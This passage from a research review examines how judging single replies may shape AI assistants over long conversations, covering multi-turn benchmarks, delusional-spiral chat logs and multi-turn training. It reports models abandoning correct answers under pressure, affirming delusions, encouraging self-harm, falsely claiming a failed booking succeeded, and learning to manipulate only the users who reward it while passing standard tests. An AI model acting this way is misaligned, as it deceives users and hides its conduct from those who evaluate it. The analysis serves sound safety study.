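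A little experience did not correct the mistake. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues required some participants to use AI for two tasks and others to work alone. When everyone could then choose, those who had used AI chose it for 44.5% of further easy tasks, while those who had worked alone chose it for 27.7%. The people who had used AI were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster.

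These results resemble naivety, because people relied on AI more than the stated preferences implied. But the cause may be a wrong forecast of the time saved rather than present bias. The stated preferences and the actual choices also came from different people, and the researchers counted any prompt as use, even one typed out of curiosity. A more direct test would be to ask students to predict how many solutions they will request next week, and then count how many those same students request. Only a few seconds were at stake in these experiments, so they can't show whether people would keep making the mistake after it had led them to fail an exam.

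### Ratings before and after people act

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of harm in ordinary use. Claude models classified 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 by whether they might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgments, or take over decisions that should express the user's values. Anthropic reports severe cases in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for decisions. In some of the severe cases for beliefs, Claude confirmed a user's delusions. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software.

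These figures count conversations that could do harm, and signs of actual harm were rarer. About 1 in 2,100 conversations suggested that the user had adopted a false belief and acted on it. About 1 in 5,600 suggested that the user had acted against their own values, such as by sending a message Claude had written and regretting it. The true numbers may be higher, since people who regret a message have little reason to return and tell the assistant. Users mostly asked for this kind of help, with questions such as "what should I do?", and rarely objected to the reply.

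Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average where users seemed to have acted on Claude's words or judgments against their own values, but it stayed above average where users had adopted a false belief.

This looks like the pattern the argument predicts, with approval in the moment and regret later, but it is partly true by definition. The classifier often identified harmful actions by users' expressions of regret, and people who express regret will naturally give lower ratings. The result for false beliefs is more informative. Those users had already acted, in some cases by ending relationships or confronting people, and still approved of the conversation. Later ratings would not have revealed the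 problem, because the users had not discovered that they were wrong.

Training on thumbs-up ratings alone would probably favor harmful replies, but user ratings are only one possible training signal. Sharma and colleagues therefore also tested a reward model like those used to train Claude, which Anthropic had trained to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgment, generated up to 32 replies to each, and kept the reply the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more replies changed the share of harmful ones little, which suggests that the reward model neither favored nor discouraged them much. The prompts were artificial, and the model that labeled the replies sometimes labeled nearly identical ones differently.

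Of these studies, the reward-model test comes closest to how developers train assistants, but it involved no users. Ibrahim and colleagues and the OpenAI and MIT team changed their assistants' behavior mainly through instructions, Kirk and colleagues used steering vectors, and Liu and colleagues varied only whether people had an assistant. Their experiments can show how a warm, flattering or answer-giving assistant affects people, but not whether judging one reply at a time produces such an assistant. The online shop experiment did compare assistants trained on different judgments, but each person used one for only about five minutes.

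## What multi-turn evaluations and chat logs show

Multi-turn evaluations measure how an assistant behaves over a conversation, whereas the experiments on dependence measured its effects on people. Another AI model usually takes the user's place, and researchers can run thousands of these evaluations cheaply and repeat them on each new model. They therefore supply most of the evidence on whether current assistants get worse as a conversation goes on.

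### How a multi-turn evaluation works

A multi-turn evaluation needs an assistant, a user and a scorer. The user may be a script of fixed messages, or a language model that plays a role and reacts to each reply. The scorer may be a program that checks an answer, or an AI judge that rates each reply or the whole transcript. Most of the tests described here run for 2 to 25 turns.

Li and colleagues' survey of multi-turn work distinguishes static tests from interactive ones. A static test fixes the transcript in advance, so the assistant's replies can't change the user's next message. MT-Bench, an early and widely used set of 80 two-turn conversations, largely works this way. In an interactive test, the assistant can draw out a missing fact with a good question or misdirect the conversation with a bad guess.

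A test of single replies can miss an assistant's failure to account for earlier turns. For example, someone has $6,000 in savings and wants to keep at least $3,000. Over an evening, they ask an assistant about three purchases, one at a time. Each time, it subtracts only that purchase's price from $6,000 and says they can afford it.

| Request | Reply | Left after this purchase alone | Left after all purchases so far |
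|---|---|---|---|
| A course for $1,200 | Yes | $4,800 | $4,800 |
| A flight for $1,100 | Yes | $4,900 | $3,700 |
| A phone for $900 | Yes | $5,100 | $2,800 |

A single-turn test would present each request separately with the same two figures, and all three replies would pass. The conversation fails because the person ends up with less than they wanted to keep. A scorer who reads the earlier turns can catch the mistake at the third reply. But only an interactive test can credit an assistant for asking at the start what else the person plans to buy, because a scripted user would not answer.

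### Instructions that arrive in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) took tasks that models usually do well and split the instructions over several messages. In one task, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, a simulated user first asks only how long the boy needs to get ready, then adds one fact per message. An assistant that learns the rate and the target before it learns about the melting may answer three hours and then have to correct itself.

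The experiment tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Models averaged 90% when they got the whole instruction at once and 65% when it arrived in pieces. Scores fell even in two-turn conversations. The rules favored the models, which could attempt an answer on any turn and succeeded as soon as one attempt was right.

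Most of the loss was in reliability, meaning that models often failed at tasks they could still do. According to *SeDT* (2026), the models' best-case performance fell by 16%, while the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task grew by 112%.

Newer models have the same problem to a lesser degree. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 627 instructions in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 14 points out of 100, Grok 4.5 lost 16 and the older GPT-4o lost 19. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a smaller loss when models answered questions using retrieved documents. GPT-5.6 Luna lost an average of 5.4 points on F1, a measure of how closely an answer matches the correct one.

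Laban and Hayashi's explanation is that models guess at missing details, offer a full solution too early and then rely on it too much. Li and colleagues replayed finished conversations to test whether a model's own earlier replies make its later replies worse. They kept the user's messages, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write the last reply again. The average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7. In a smaller sample, they repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply. The gain was almost the same as with a single word, so a shorter history does not explain the improvement.

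The gain of 2.7 points is only about a seventh of the average loss, but it combines large effects in opposite directions. Scores rose by 22 points on tasks that required calling software functions and fell by 13 points on programming, where the earlier replies were evidently useful. Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong, and in 64% of them at least one replacement improved the result. That figure probably overstates the harm done by single replies, because the researchers selected failures and tried several replacements in each, and a retry sometimes succeeds by luck.

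### Holding a correct position under pressure

Other tests use a simulated user who is wrong and keeps insisting. Two 2025 tests used pressure planned in advance. TRUTH DECAY used multiple-choice dialogues, and SYCON-Bench used five-turn conversations in which the user followed one of a few fixed lines of persuasion.

Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, instead had an AI user respond to what the assistant had just written, for up to 25 turns. The user holds a false belief, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight. It must bring a new argument each time and may never concede. A second set of conversations starts from a stereotype about a group of people. An AI judge records a collapse only if the assistant states the false belief or stereotype as a general truth in its own voice. Each column in the table covers 100 conversations per model.

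| Model | False belief: collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 25 | Stereotype: collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

A five-turn test would have missed many of these failures, but the figures do not show that the assistants became more likely to collapse as the conversations went on. Each conversation stops at its first collapse, so the total number of collapses can only rise with more turns, even if the chance of collapse on each turn stays the same. When GPT-5.6 Terra faced a false belief, 27% of the conversations still going after turn 5 collapsed by turn 10, and 15% of those still going after turn 10 collapsed by turn 15. The later figure may be lower because only the easier questions were left, so these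 results do not show whether the model's resistance weakened.

The models' written reasoning shows that they often gave in without losing track of the correct answer. In the conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, and held to this until turn 12. Its reasoning on that turn described agreement as a lie and planned to add a correction, but the reply agreed without one. For the four models whose reasoning Tang and colleagues could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50 to 89% of the collapses they examined. Emotional appeals seemed to work best. The assistant's position weakened on 44% of the turns that used one, compared with 26% of all turns.

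*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tries to apply more ordinary pressure than arguing 24 times about traffic lights. In one example, a team lead suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose and wants help with a complaint. Each of the 500 scenarios runs for five turns. An AI judge scores separately whether the assistant goes beyond the evidence to please the user and whether it acknowledges what the user has shared. The paper criticizes SYCON-Bench for not distinguishing between giving in to pressure and changing one's mind for good reason.

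Rates of sycophancy ranged from 26% of scenarios for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27%. The researchers wrote each scenario in two versions and preferred the one that had elicited sycophancy from another model, so these rates do not describe everyday use. They also report that 94% of the failures the judge cited came after the first reply. Four of the five replies come after the first, so an even spread would put 80% of failures there. The scenarios also build up pressure as they go, and an assistant cannot abandon a position before it has stated one, so the 94% figure is not strong evidence of decline.

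A system prompt that told the models to put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy rate from 27% to 3% and Gemini's from 64% to 7%. It also made them colder, and the share of scenarios in which Gemini failed to respond properly to what the user had shared rose from 5.5% to 42%. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth lowered Gemini's sycophancy rate to 25% without this side effect, but Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules.

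### Memory and long context

Assistants increasingly carry information from one conversation to the next. A memory system extracts short notes from a chat, retrieves the relevant ones later and adds them to the model's input. The assistant's behavior toward one person can therefore change over weeks without further training.

Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested how context affects sycophancy using two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Stored user profiles were associated with the largest increases in overly affirmative replies, up 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models reflected a user's viewpoint more only when they could accurately infer it from the conversations. Some models also became more agreeable after reading artificial conversations unrelated to the user, so a long input may itself make models more agreeable. *Recalling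 Too Well* (2026) tested three popular memory systems and likewise found that they may increase sycophancy.

These results are mixed evidence for the case against judging single replies. They support the worry that an assistant can become more agreeable the longer someone uses it. But the same trained model behaves differently with and without a profile, so the design of the memory system is partly responsible.

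### What developers report

OpenAI and Anthropic now include long conversations in the system cards they publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT, describes simulated users who adapt to the assistant's replies as they talk at length about their mental health, their emotional reliance on the assistant or self-harm. The card's table gives the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI chose hard cases, so the error rates are higher than in normal use.

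| Topic | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% | 97.7% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% | 96.5% |
| Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% | 91.1% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, only the decline on self-harm was statistically significant. The share of replies that comply doesn't show how many conversations are free of violations. If conversations had 20 replies and each reply had an independent 96.1% chance of complying, only 45% of conversations would be free of violations. If the violations were clustered in a few conversations, about 96% could be free of them. Because the score is still calculated reply by reply, it would not count a harmful pattern made up of replies that each comply.

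OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the danger is typically clear only from the conversation as a whole. OpenAI reports significant gains on all of these tests.

Anthropic tests longer conversations because a model's behavior sometimes changes as the user shares more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows why both single-turn and multi-turn tests are necessary. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns. Claude Opus 5 also behaved much like its predecessor over several turns, though in some conversations about reducing harm its replies were longer and more detailed than Anthropic wanted.

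Anthropic has relied partly on instructions to improve these results. Safety instructions in the Claude app's system prompt improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests in both short and long tests. After Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 got worse at handling some discussions of suicide and self-harm, Anthropic largely dealt with the problem by changing the same prompt.

### Chat logs from 19 people

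Real conversations avoid the doubts about simulated users, but researchers rarely get to see those that went badly wrong. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, led by Jared Moore of Stanford University, is an exception. Dupré (2026) reported on it for the magazine *Futurism* in March 2026, in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*. The study covers 391,562 messages but only 19 people.

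People who reported psychological harm from a chatbot, or their families, provided all 19 logs. Some answered a survey the researchers advertised online and by word of mouth. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed in this way, and journalists referred a few whose stories they had investigated. The researchers excluded logs that were not in English, were hard to process, or showed no sign of delusions. The study therefore cannot show how common such cases are. It also has no comparison group of heavy users who were not harmed.

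About half of the logs involved supposed scientific discoveries, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved the idea that the AI was sentient. One user believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AI and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

An AI model labeled the messages, and in a sample its labels matched the majority view of human readers 78% of the time. It marked more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic, a broad category that includes any reply that shows understanding by restating what the user wrote. It applied a narrower, more troubling label to the 37.5% of messages in which the chatbots attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas.

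The replies to people in crisis were inconsistent. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to other help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 10%. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and the chatbots encouraged them in a third of these cases, although one passage of the paper gives 17%.

The logs also show that an interaction can continue across conversations, which a test that starts each conversation afresh would miss. Users averaged about 250 conversations each. Half of the conversations had no more than 14 messages, although the mean was 82 because some were extremely long. One user had the chatbot write a ritual text to preserve its personality despite the developer's safeguards, then pasted the text into one new chat after another.

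None of this evidence separates the chatbot's influence from what the user brought to the conversation. Moore told Dupré that chatbots seem to "encourage, or at least play a role in" these spirals, and the logs can't support a stronger claim.

### Why a conversation might go wrong

Trouble over long conversations is what the argument against per-response judgments predicts, but it could also have other causes, such as too few long conversations in training. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that retraining recovered 75 to 100% of the performance lost when tasks arrive in pieces. This does not show which part of the original training, if any, caused the decline.

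Long inputs may also make models less reliable or more agreeable, as the artificial conversations in Jain and Park's study suggest. The replay experiment is evidence that length is not the whole explanation, at least for the tasks it covered.

Early wrong guesses are harder to classify. A model that relies on its own mistake need not be trying to please anyone, which suggests a rival explanation, but judges of single replies may have encouraged the guessing. When they compare a complete answer with a clarifying question, they may well choose the answer because it seems more useful at that moment. Models could also learn to guess from the sample answers they imitate earlier in training, if few of those answers begin with a question.

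Giving in to pressure fits the argument better. When a model's reasoning contains the right answer but its reply abandons it, the model seems to have learned to agree rather than forgotten the answer. The accuracy prompt in *FIGS* also shows that models can often resist when told to. Neither result shows where they learned to agree. Models resisted stereotypes much more strongly than false beliefs, and Tang and colleagues suspect the reason is that training against harmful replies explicitly penalizes endorsing a stereotype. If they are right, what judges reward matters a great deal, and some behavior that models learn from judgments of single replies persists over many turns.

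A controlled experiment could separate these causes. It would start with one model that can hold a conversation but has had no preference training. One copy would learn from judgments of single replies, another from judgments of whole conversations, and a third would get no preference training. The first two would have the same prompts and judges, and the judges would read the same total amount of text for each. All three would then talk with the same simulated users for 1, 5 and 25 turns.

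The copies should be compared by how far each one declines. If the copy trained on single replies fell from 90% to 65% and the copy trained on whole conversations fell from 88% to 80%, the choice to judge single replies would account for 17 of the 25 points the first copy lost. If both fell by 25 points, something else would be the cause. The third copy would show whether judging single replies makes the decline worse or only fails to correct a decline that was already there.

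None of these evaluations made that comparison. Tang and colleagues came nearest when they tested three versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, from before and after its further training. But the earliest version often got stuck repeating one reply, so its scores are weak evidence about resistance. Even without that problem, the test would have measured only the combined effect of all the further training. The online shop experiment did train one model on two kinds of judgment, but the judge read the whole conversation in both cases, and the only difference was whether it knew the outcome. Research on multi-turn training comes closer, because researchers train copies of one model in different ways.

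### Simulated users and real ones

Simulated users follow their instructions fairly well. Laban and Hayashi checked several hundred conversations by hand and found errors by the simulator or the scoring software in fewer than 5%. But they say these conversations do not represent real ones. Their simulated user always supplies all the necessary facts in the end and never goes off topic, so they think real conversations probably go worse.

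Tests of pressure may be biased in the opposite direction, because a real person who argues about traffic lights will usually get bored, change their mind or look it up. The choice of simulator can also affect the result. When Tang and colleagues replaced their AI user with a weaker model, DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate of collapse by turn 25 fell from 92% to 75%. Fixed scripts from SYCON-Bench produced collapse in 20% of conversations by turn 5, compared with 50% for the adaptive user. Sycophancy rates in *FIGS*, however, were about the same with three simulators.

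GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on self-harm in OpenAI's tests with simulated users, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model with real users. The simulation may have exaggerated the problem, or such replies may be too rare in ordinary traffic for a trial to detect. OpenAI said it would keep investigating the difference.

A bigger gap between these tests and real use is the time they cover. Even 25 turns may take less than an hour, while the people in the chat logs exchanged messages over months. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that some risks show up only as a trend. A steady increase in mentions of depressed thoughts over many sessions may mean a lot, even though one mention may mean little, and a test of one session cannot distinguish the two. They want researchers to treat the assistant as an intervention and measure how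 its users change.

The experiments lasting weeks did this, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that these experiments have limits. Participants talk to the assistant on a schedule, know they are being recorded, and sometimes drop out. Longer simulations would not solve the problem either. They can show how an assistant behaves on the hundredth turn, but not how the conversation has affected a person, because a simulated user has no skills to lose or friends to neglect.

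## Training on whole conversations and later outcomes

One remedy is to have judges compare two complete conversations instead of two replies, or judge a reply only after seeing what it led to. Since 2024, several research teams have trained assistants on both kinds of judgment.

### Why a clarifying question looks worse than an answer

Suppose a user asks an assistant when the football season starts. The assistant can give the date for American football, or ask whether the user means American football or soccer. A judge who reads just these two replies sees that only the first answers the question.

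Suppose the people who send this message are evenly split between the two sports, a correct answer is worth 10, a wrong one is worth nothing, and an extra turn subtracts 1. Answering immediately is then worth 5 on average. Asking which sport the user means is worth 9, because it leads to the right answer one turn later. If 95% of users meant American football, answering immediately would be worth 9.5 and asking would still be worth 9. So a judge who sees how conversations end would sometimes prefer a question and sometimes a direct answer.

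*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) shows such a reversal in a programming task. A simulated user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately supplied code, which also deleted common words, though the user hadn't asked for that. The other asked how the user wanted the text handled. An AI judge of helpfulness scored the code higher. When the scoring also covered the next two or three simulated turns, the question scored much higher than the code because it led to code that worked.

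In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that judges of single replies favor complete answers that assume too much, though they did not test human judges. They trained small models to ask better clarifying questions about ambiguous Google searches. In one version, a reward model built from ordinary single-reply preferences ranked the candidate questions. In the other, simulated users answered each question, saw the model's next reply, and preferred whichever question had led to the answer they wanted. The table shows how closely the final answers matched the accepted ones (F1).

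| Model | Before preference training | Single-reply judgments | Judgments after the next turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma (7B) | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Waiting for the next turns before judging a reply added about 4 to 6 points. Part of the gain may not come from waiting, because the later judgments checked answers against the same kind of answer key as the final test, while the reward model had learned from general preferences. These models asked a question every time. Versions that could choose between asking and answering asked about 60% of the time and scored 3 to 4 points higher than models that always answered.

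### One verdict for many replies

Judging complete conversations yields far fewer labels than judging single replies. Twenty replies produce ten labels if a judge picks between two replies at each of ten turns, but only one if the judge picks between two complete ten-turn conversations. That one label doesn't show which reply made the difference, which is the credit-assignment problem again.

For example, someone wants a letter for a job application. In the first conversation, the assistant asks which job it is for, writes a suitable letter, and calls it perfect although the company's name is misspelled. In the second, the assistant guesses the wrong job, rewrites the letter after the user objects, and catches the misspelling. A judge prefers the first conversation. If training rewards every reply in the preferred conversation and penalizes every reply in the other, it encourages the assistant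 to overlook a misspelling and discourages it from catching one.

Such mistakes cancel out over a very large number of conversations. Learning is faster with a value function, a model that predicts from the conversation so far how likely a judge is to prefer the finished conversation to a typical alternative. Each reply then gets credit for the change it causes in that prediction. Suppose, for simplicity, that the user's messages leave the prediction unchanged.

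| Point in the first conversation | Predicted chance of winning | Credit for the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | – |
| After the question about the job | 70% | +20 points |
| After the letter | 80% | +10 points |
| After "It's perfect" | 65% | −15 points |

The credits add up to 15 points, the difference between the first prediction and the last. The whole conversation is better than a typical one, but its third reply still receives negative credit. This method works only if the value function's predictions are accurate.

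*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* uses this approach in a method called MTPO (multi-turn preference optimization):

1. The current assistant holds two conversations that start from the same situation.
2. A preference model compares their final states. Each final state includes the whole conversation, so early replies count too. The output is the probability that a judge would prefer the first.
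3. A value function estimates that probability at each turn and assigns credit to each reply.
4. Training makes replies with positive credit more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, and the process repeats.

The assistant competes against itself, so the standard it has to beat rises as it improves. In a simplified setting, MTPO provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, which here is a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time once the penalty is included. Unlike the Bradley-Terry formula, MTPO doesn't need to give every conversation a fixed score, which helps if judges' preferences are circular, so that they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

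The main test was Education Dialogue, in which a language model playing a teacher explained a topic to another playing a student. The student had a favorite way of learning, such as class discussion, that was hidden from the teacher at first. Google's Gemini Ultra judged the lessons. In 1,000 comparisons between versions of a small model, it chose lessons from a variant of MTPO over lessons from single-reply RLHF 72.3% of the time. RLHF trained on whole conversations beat single-reply RLHF only 54.8% of the time, so training on whole conversations added little by itself in this model. The training algorithm mattered more, but a similar algorithm did worse than RLHF when it was trained on single replies.

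The result is also limited by the judge's instructions, which defined a good lesson by qualities "other than whether the student was able to understand the topic", such as clear, enthusiastic teaching that encouraged questions. MTPO produced lessons that the judge liked better as a whole. Nobody measured whether the student learned more, and a simulated student would have provided little evidence of that.

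### Practice on the assistant's own conversations

Education Dialogue also included single-reply training in which the judge saw a simulated continuation of each reply. It did no better than ordinary single-reply training, winning 48.5% of comparisons. One proposed explanation is that the continuations show what the old assistant would do next, so they become misleading as training changes the assistant.

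Training on stored conversations creates a related problem. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Regressing the Relative Future* that the earlier replies in these conversations usually come from another model. If that model always asked which job the letter was for, the new model practices writing letters only when it already knows the job. In real use, it may guess the wrong job and have to recover, which it has never practiced.

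REFUEL has the current assistant talk with a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn. At that turn, the assistant writes two different replies and continues the conversation to its end from each. A reward model scores both complete conversations, and training uses the difference between the scores as an estimate of how much better one reply was. If the two versions of the job-letter conversation split at the third turn, they share the same question and letter, so neither the question nor the letter can explain the difference in scores.

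The estimate is right on average, but the result from a single pair is noisy. Suppose that asking about the job raises the chance of a good letter from 50% to 70%. In a single pair, asking leads to a better result than guessing 35% of the time, guessing leads to a better result 15% of the time, and the two results are equally good or bad 50% of the time. About 46 pairs are needed for the true difference to be twice the standard error of the estimate. That number rises quickly if the effect is smaller or if the conversation is longer and has more chance events.

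Gao and colleagues separated the benefit of training on the assistant's own conversations from the benefit of counting later turns. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model to the same starting model, Llama 3 8B, averaged over five turns.

| Earlier replies come from | Trains only the last reply | Trains replies at every turn on the final result |
|---|---|---|
| Stored conversations | 51.5% | 54.2% |
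| The current assistant | 54.2% | 56.6% |

Each change adds between two and three points, but the averages don't show a trade-off between early and late turns. From the first turn to the fifth, the share of comparisons won by the model in the top left cell fell from 60.0% to 48.4%, while REFUEL's rose from 55.2% to 58.6%. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B had a better average than REFUEL, at 61.2%, and REFUEL had a higher win rate only on the fourth and fifth turns. Another language model played the user throughout.

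### Half an hour with real people

Wu and colleagues do have evidence from real users. When CollabLLM trains an assistant, it simulates several continuations of each candidate reply and averages their scores:

score of a reply = average of (task success + engagement − length penalty)

An AI judge rates engagement, and a penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write. The assistant then learns to give high-scoring replies. MONA relies on an approver's foresight instead of simulated results.

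In simulations, CollabLLM improved performance on documents, programming and mathematics by an average of 18.5% relative to the best baseline. The absolute gains were smaller. In mathematics, for example, accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, from 12.5% to 16.5%, a relative gain of 32%. The model also improved by 46.3% on interactivity, but its training had directly rewarded a similar quality.

In the user study, 201 people wrote a blog post, story or personal statement with one of three assistants, over at least eight turns. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. Ratings of the original model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while ratings of CollabLLM rose. The study shows that an assistant can help people finish a task by looking somewhat further ahead, but the sessions averaged only about half an hour, so we don't know whether anyone wrote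 better a month later.

CollabLLM also learned to ask for clarification too often. In a separate test, it asked on 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model, but it also asked on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%. Users complained that it made them repeat information they had already given.

### The users in the simulation

All of these methods rely on simulated users during training, because a real person can't have the same conversation several times with different replies. Errors in the simulation then carry over to the assistant. If simulated users answer every clarifying question patiently, training will underestimate how annoying the questions are.

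*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (October 2026) reports that simulators trained on real chats write naturally but are extremely poor at pursuing their assigned goal. Its remedy is further training that rewards both natural writing and pursuit of the goal.

*MIMESIS* (2026) also uses a learned simulator to tackle credit assignment. The assistant's reward is based on the whole conversation, while the simulator's thoughts and reactions provide feedback on individual replies. The assistant receives this feedback only during training, not when it talks to users.

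In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the user simulator rates the assistant, which learns to maximize its average rating over all turns. On a test of 1,024 multi-turn tasks, assistants trained this way met more of the users' requirements than assistants trained on an outside judge's ratings. Because the ratings are averaged rather than summed, the assistant gains nothing just by adding turns, but neither averaging nor summing makes a single rating reflect later consequences any better.

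### Making the user easier to please

A more serious objection is that, even with a perfect simulation, an assistant can earn a good rating at the end of a long interaction by changing what the user wants rather than by serving the user well.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction might find that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied. If she judged the assistant at that point, she would see no problem, although this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

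In another example of the difficulty, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, and by his original preferences each exposure is worth −100. The first exposure turns him into a believer, and to a believer each exposure is worth 100. Leaving him alone is worth 0.

| Preferences used to judge | Value of three exposures |
|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
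| Bob's at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |

If training adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, changing him leads to a higher reward from the third exposure onward. If Bob judges the whole interaction at its end, changing him leads to a higher reward from the first. This is a problem for whole-conversation judgments by users, because the changed person rates everything that came before. An outside judge who reads the transcript has not gone through those changes, though the assistant may still persuade or mislead that judge.

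A longer horizon can strengthen this incentive by making slower kinds of influence possible and giving the system more time to increase its reward through them. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases, changing the user is always worthwhile over a long enough horizon if the changed user gives higher average ratings than an unchanged one ever would. But a longer horizon can also reveal the harms of influence. Clickbait gets attention today but makes people distrust later recommendations, so a system that counts only the next click will choose it, while one that optimizes over a longer period may not.

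Using the person's original preferences as the standard isn't safe either. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his first ambition would push him into years of unhappiness. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each one either rewards some unwanted influence or is so cautious that the assistant may do nothing useful. MONA avoids one route to such influence, but loses the training signal that MTPO and REFUEL get from later turns.

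Experiments show that models can learn to exploit user feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained safety-tuned models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful replies, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such behavior, a model learned to recognize those users and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change.

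Safeguards helped only partly. In one setting, the assistant learned to claim that it had booked a trip when the booking had failed with an error the user could not see. When another AI model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the assistant stopped lying but began to talk users out of the trip.

These experiments are better evidence about exploitable ratings than about long horizons, because the conversations lasted only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues tried up to ten steps, but training became unstable and they saw no clear increase in harm. They expect the risk to grow as long-horizon training methods improve. In one two-turn setting, which the researchers call unrealistic, the user's later ratings did depend on a choice the assistant had influenced, and the assistant learned to push users toward harmful choices.

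### Return visits and later approval

Companies can observe return visits much more easily than they can learn whether someone's life has improved. *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) describes a method that trains models on the user's reaction at the end of an interaction, with the explicit goal of increasing engagement. At least two deployed products also use engagement or retention to improve their models.

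*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta developed social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Training optimizes single replies within fixed conversations. Meta considers a longer period when it tests new versions on users for seven days. Seven of the eight versions deployed after launch increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in breadth, which reflects how regularly people use the chatbots, and 19.4% in depth, which measures how much active users engage.

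Meta also selected some training examples by the predicted chance that a user would send another message within ten minutes. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, some users continue because they still want more and others continue on impulse, and this prediction does not distinguish between them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* found that conversations tended to continue for longer after messages in which a chatbot misrepresented its sentience or attributed grand significance to the user. This is only a correlation, but training on continued use could favor such messages regardless of why people stayed.

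The second product is Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a value model to predict 39 signals of users' later behavior, such as whether they will report an insight, say they have acted on a plan, complain, or return within some number of days. They then ranked possible replies by a weighted combination of 26 signals and trained the assistant on pairs of high-ranked and low-ranked replies.

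Predicted return visits alone barely distinguished one reply from another. The best candidate's typical advantage was 0.010, compared with 0.140 for the combined score. This is a credit assignment problem, since a visit next week depends on much besides one reply today. The other signals arrive sooner and more often, so they provide more information for training.

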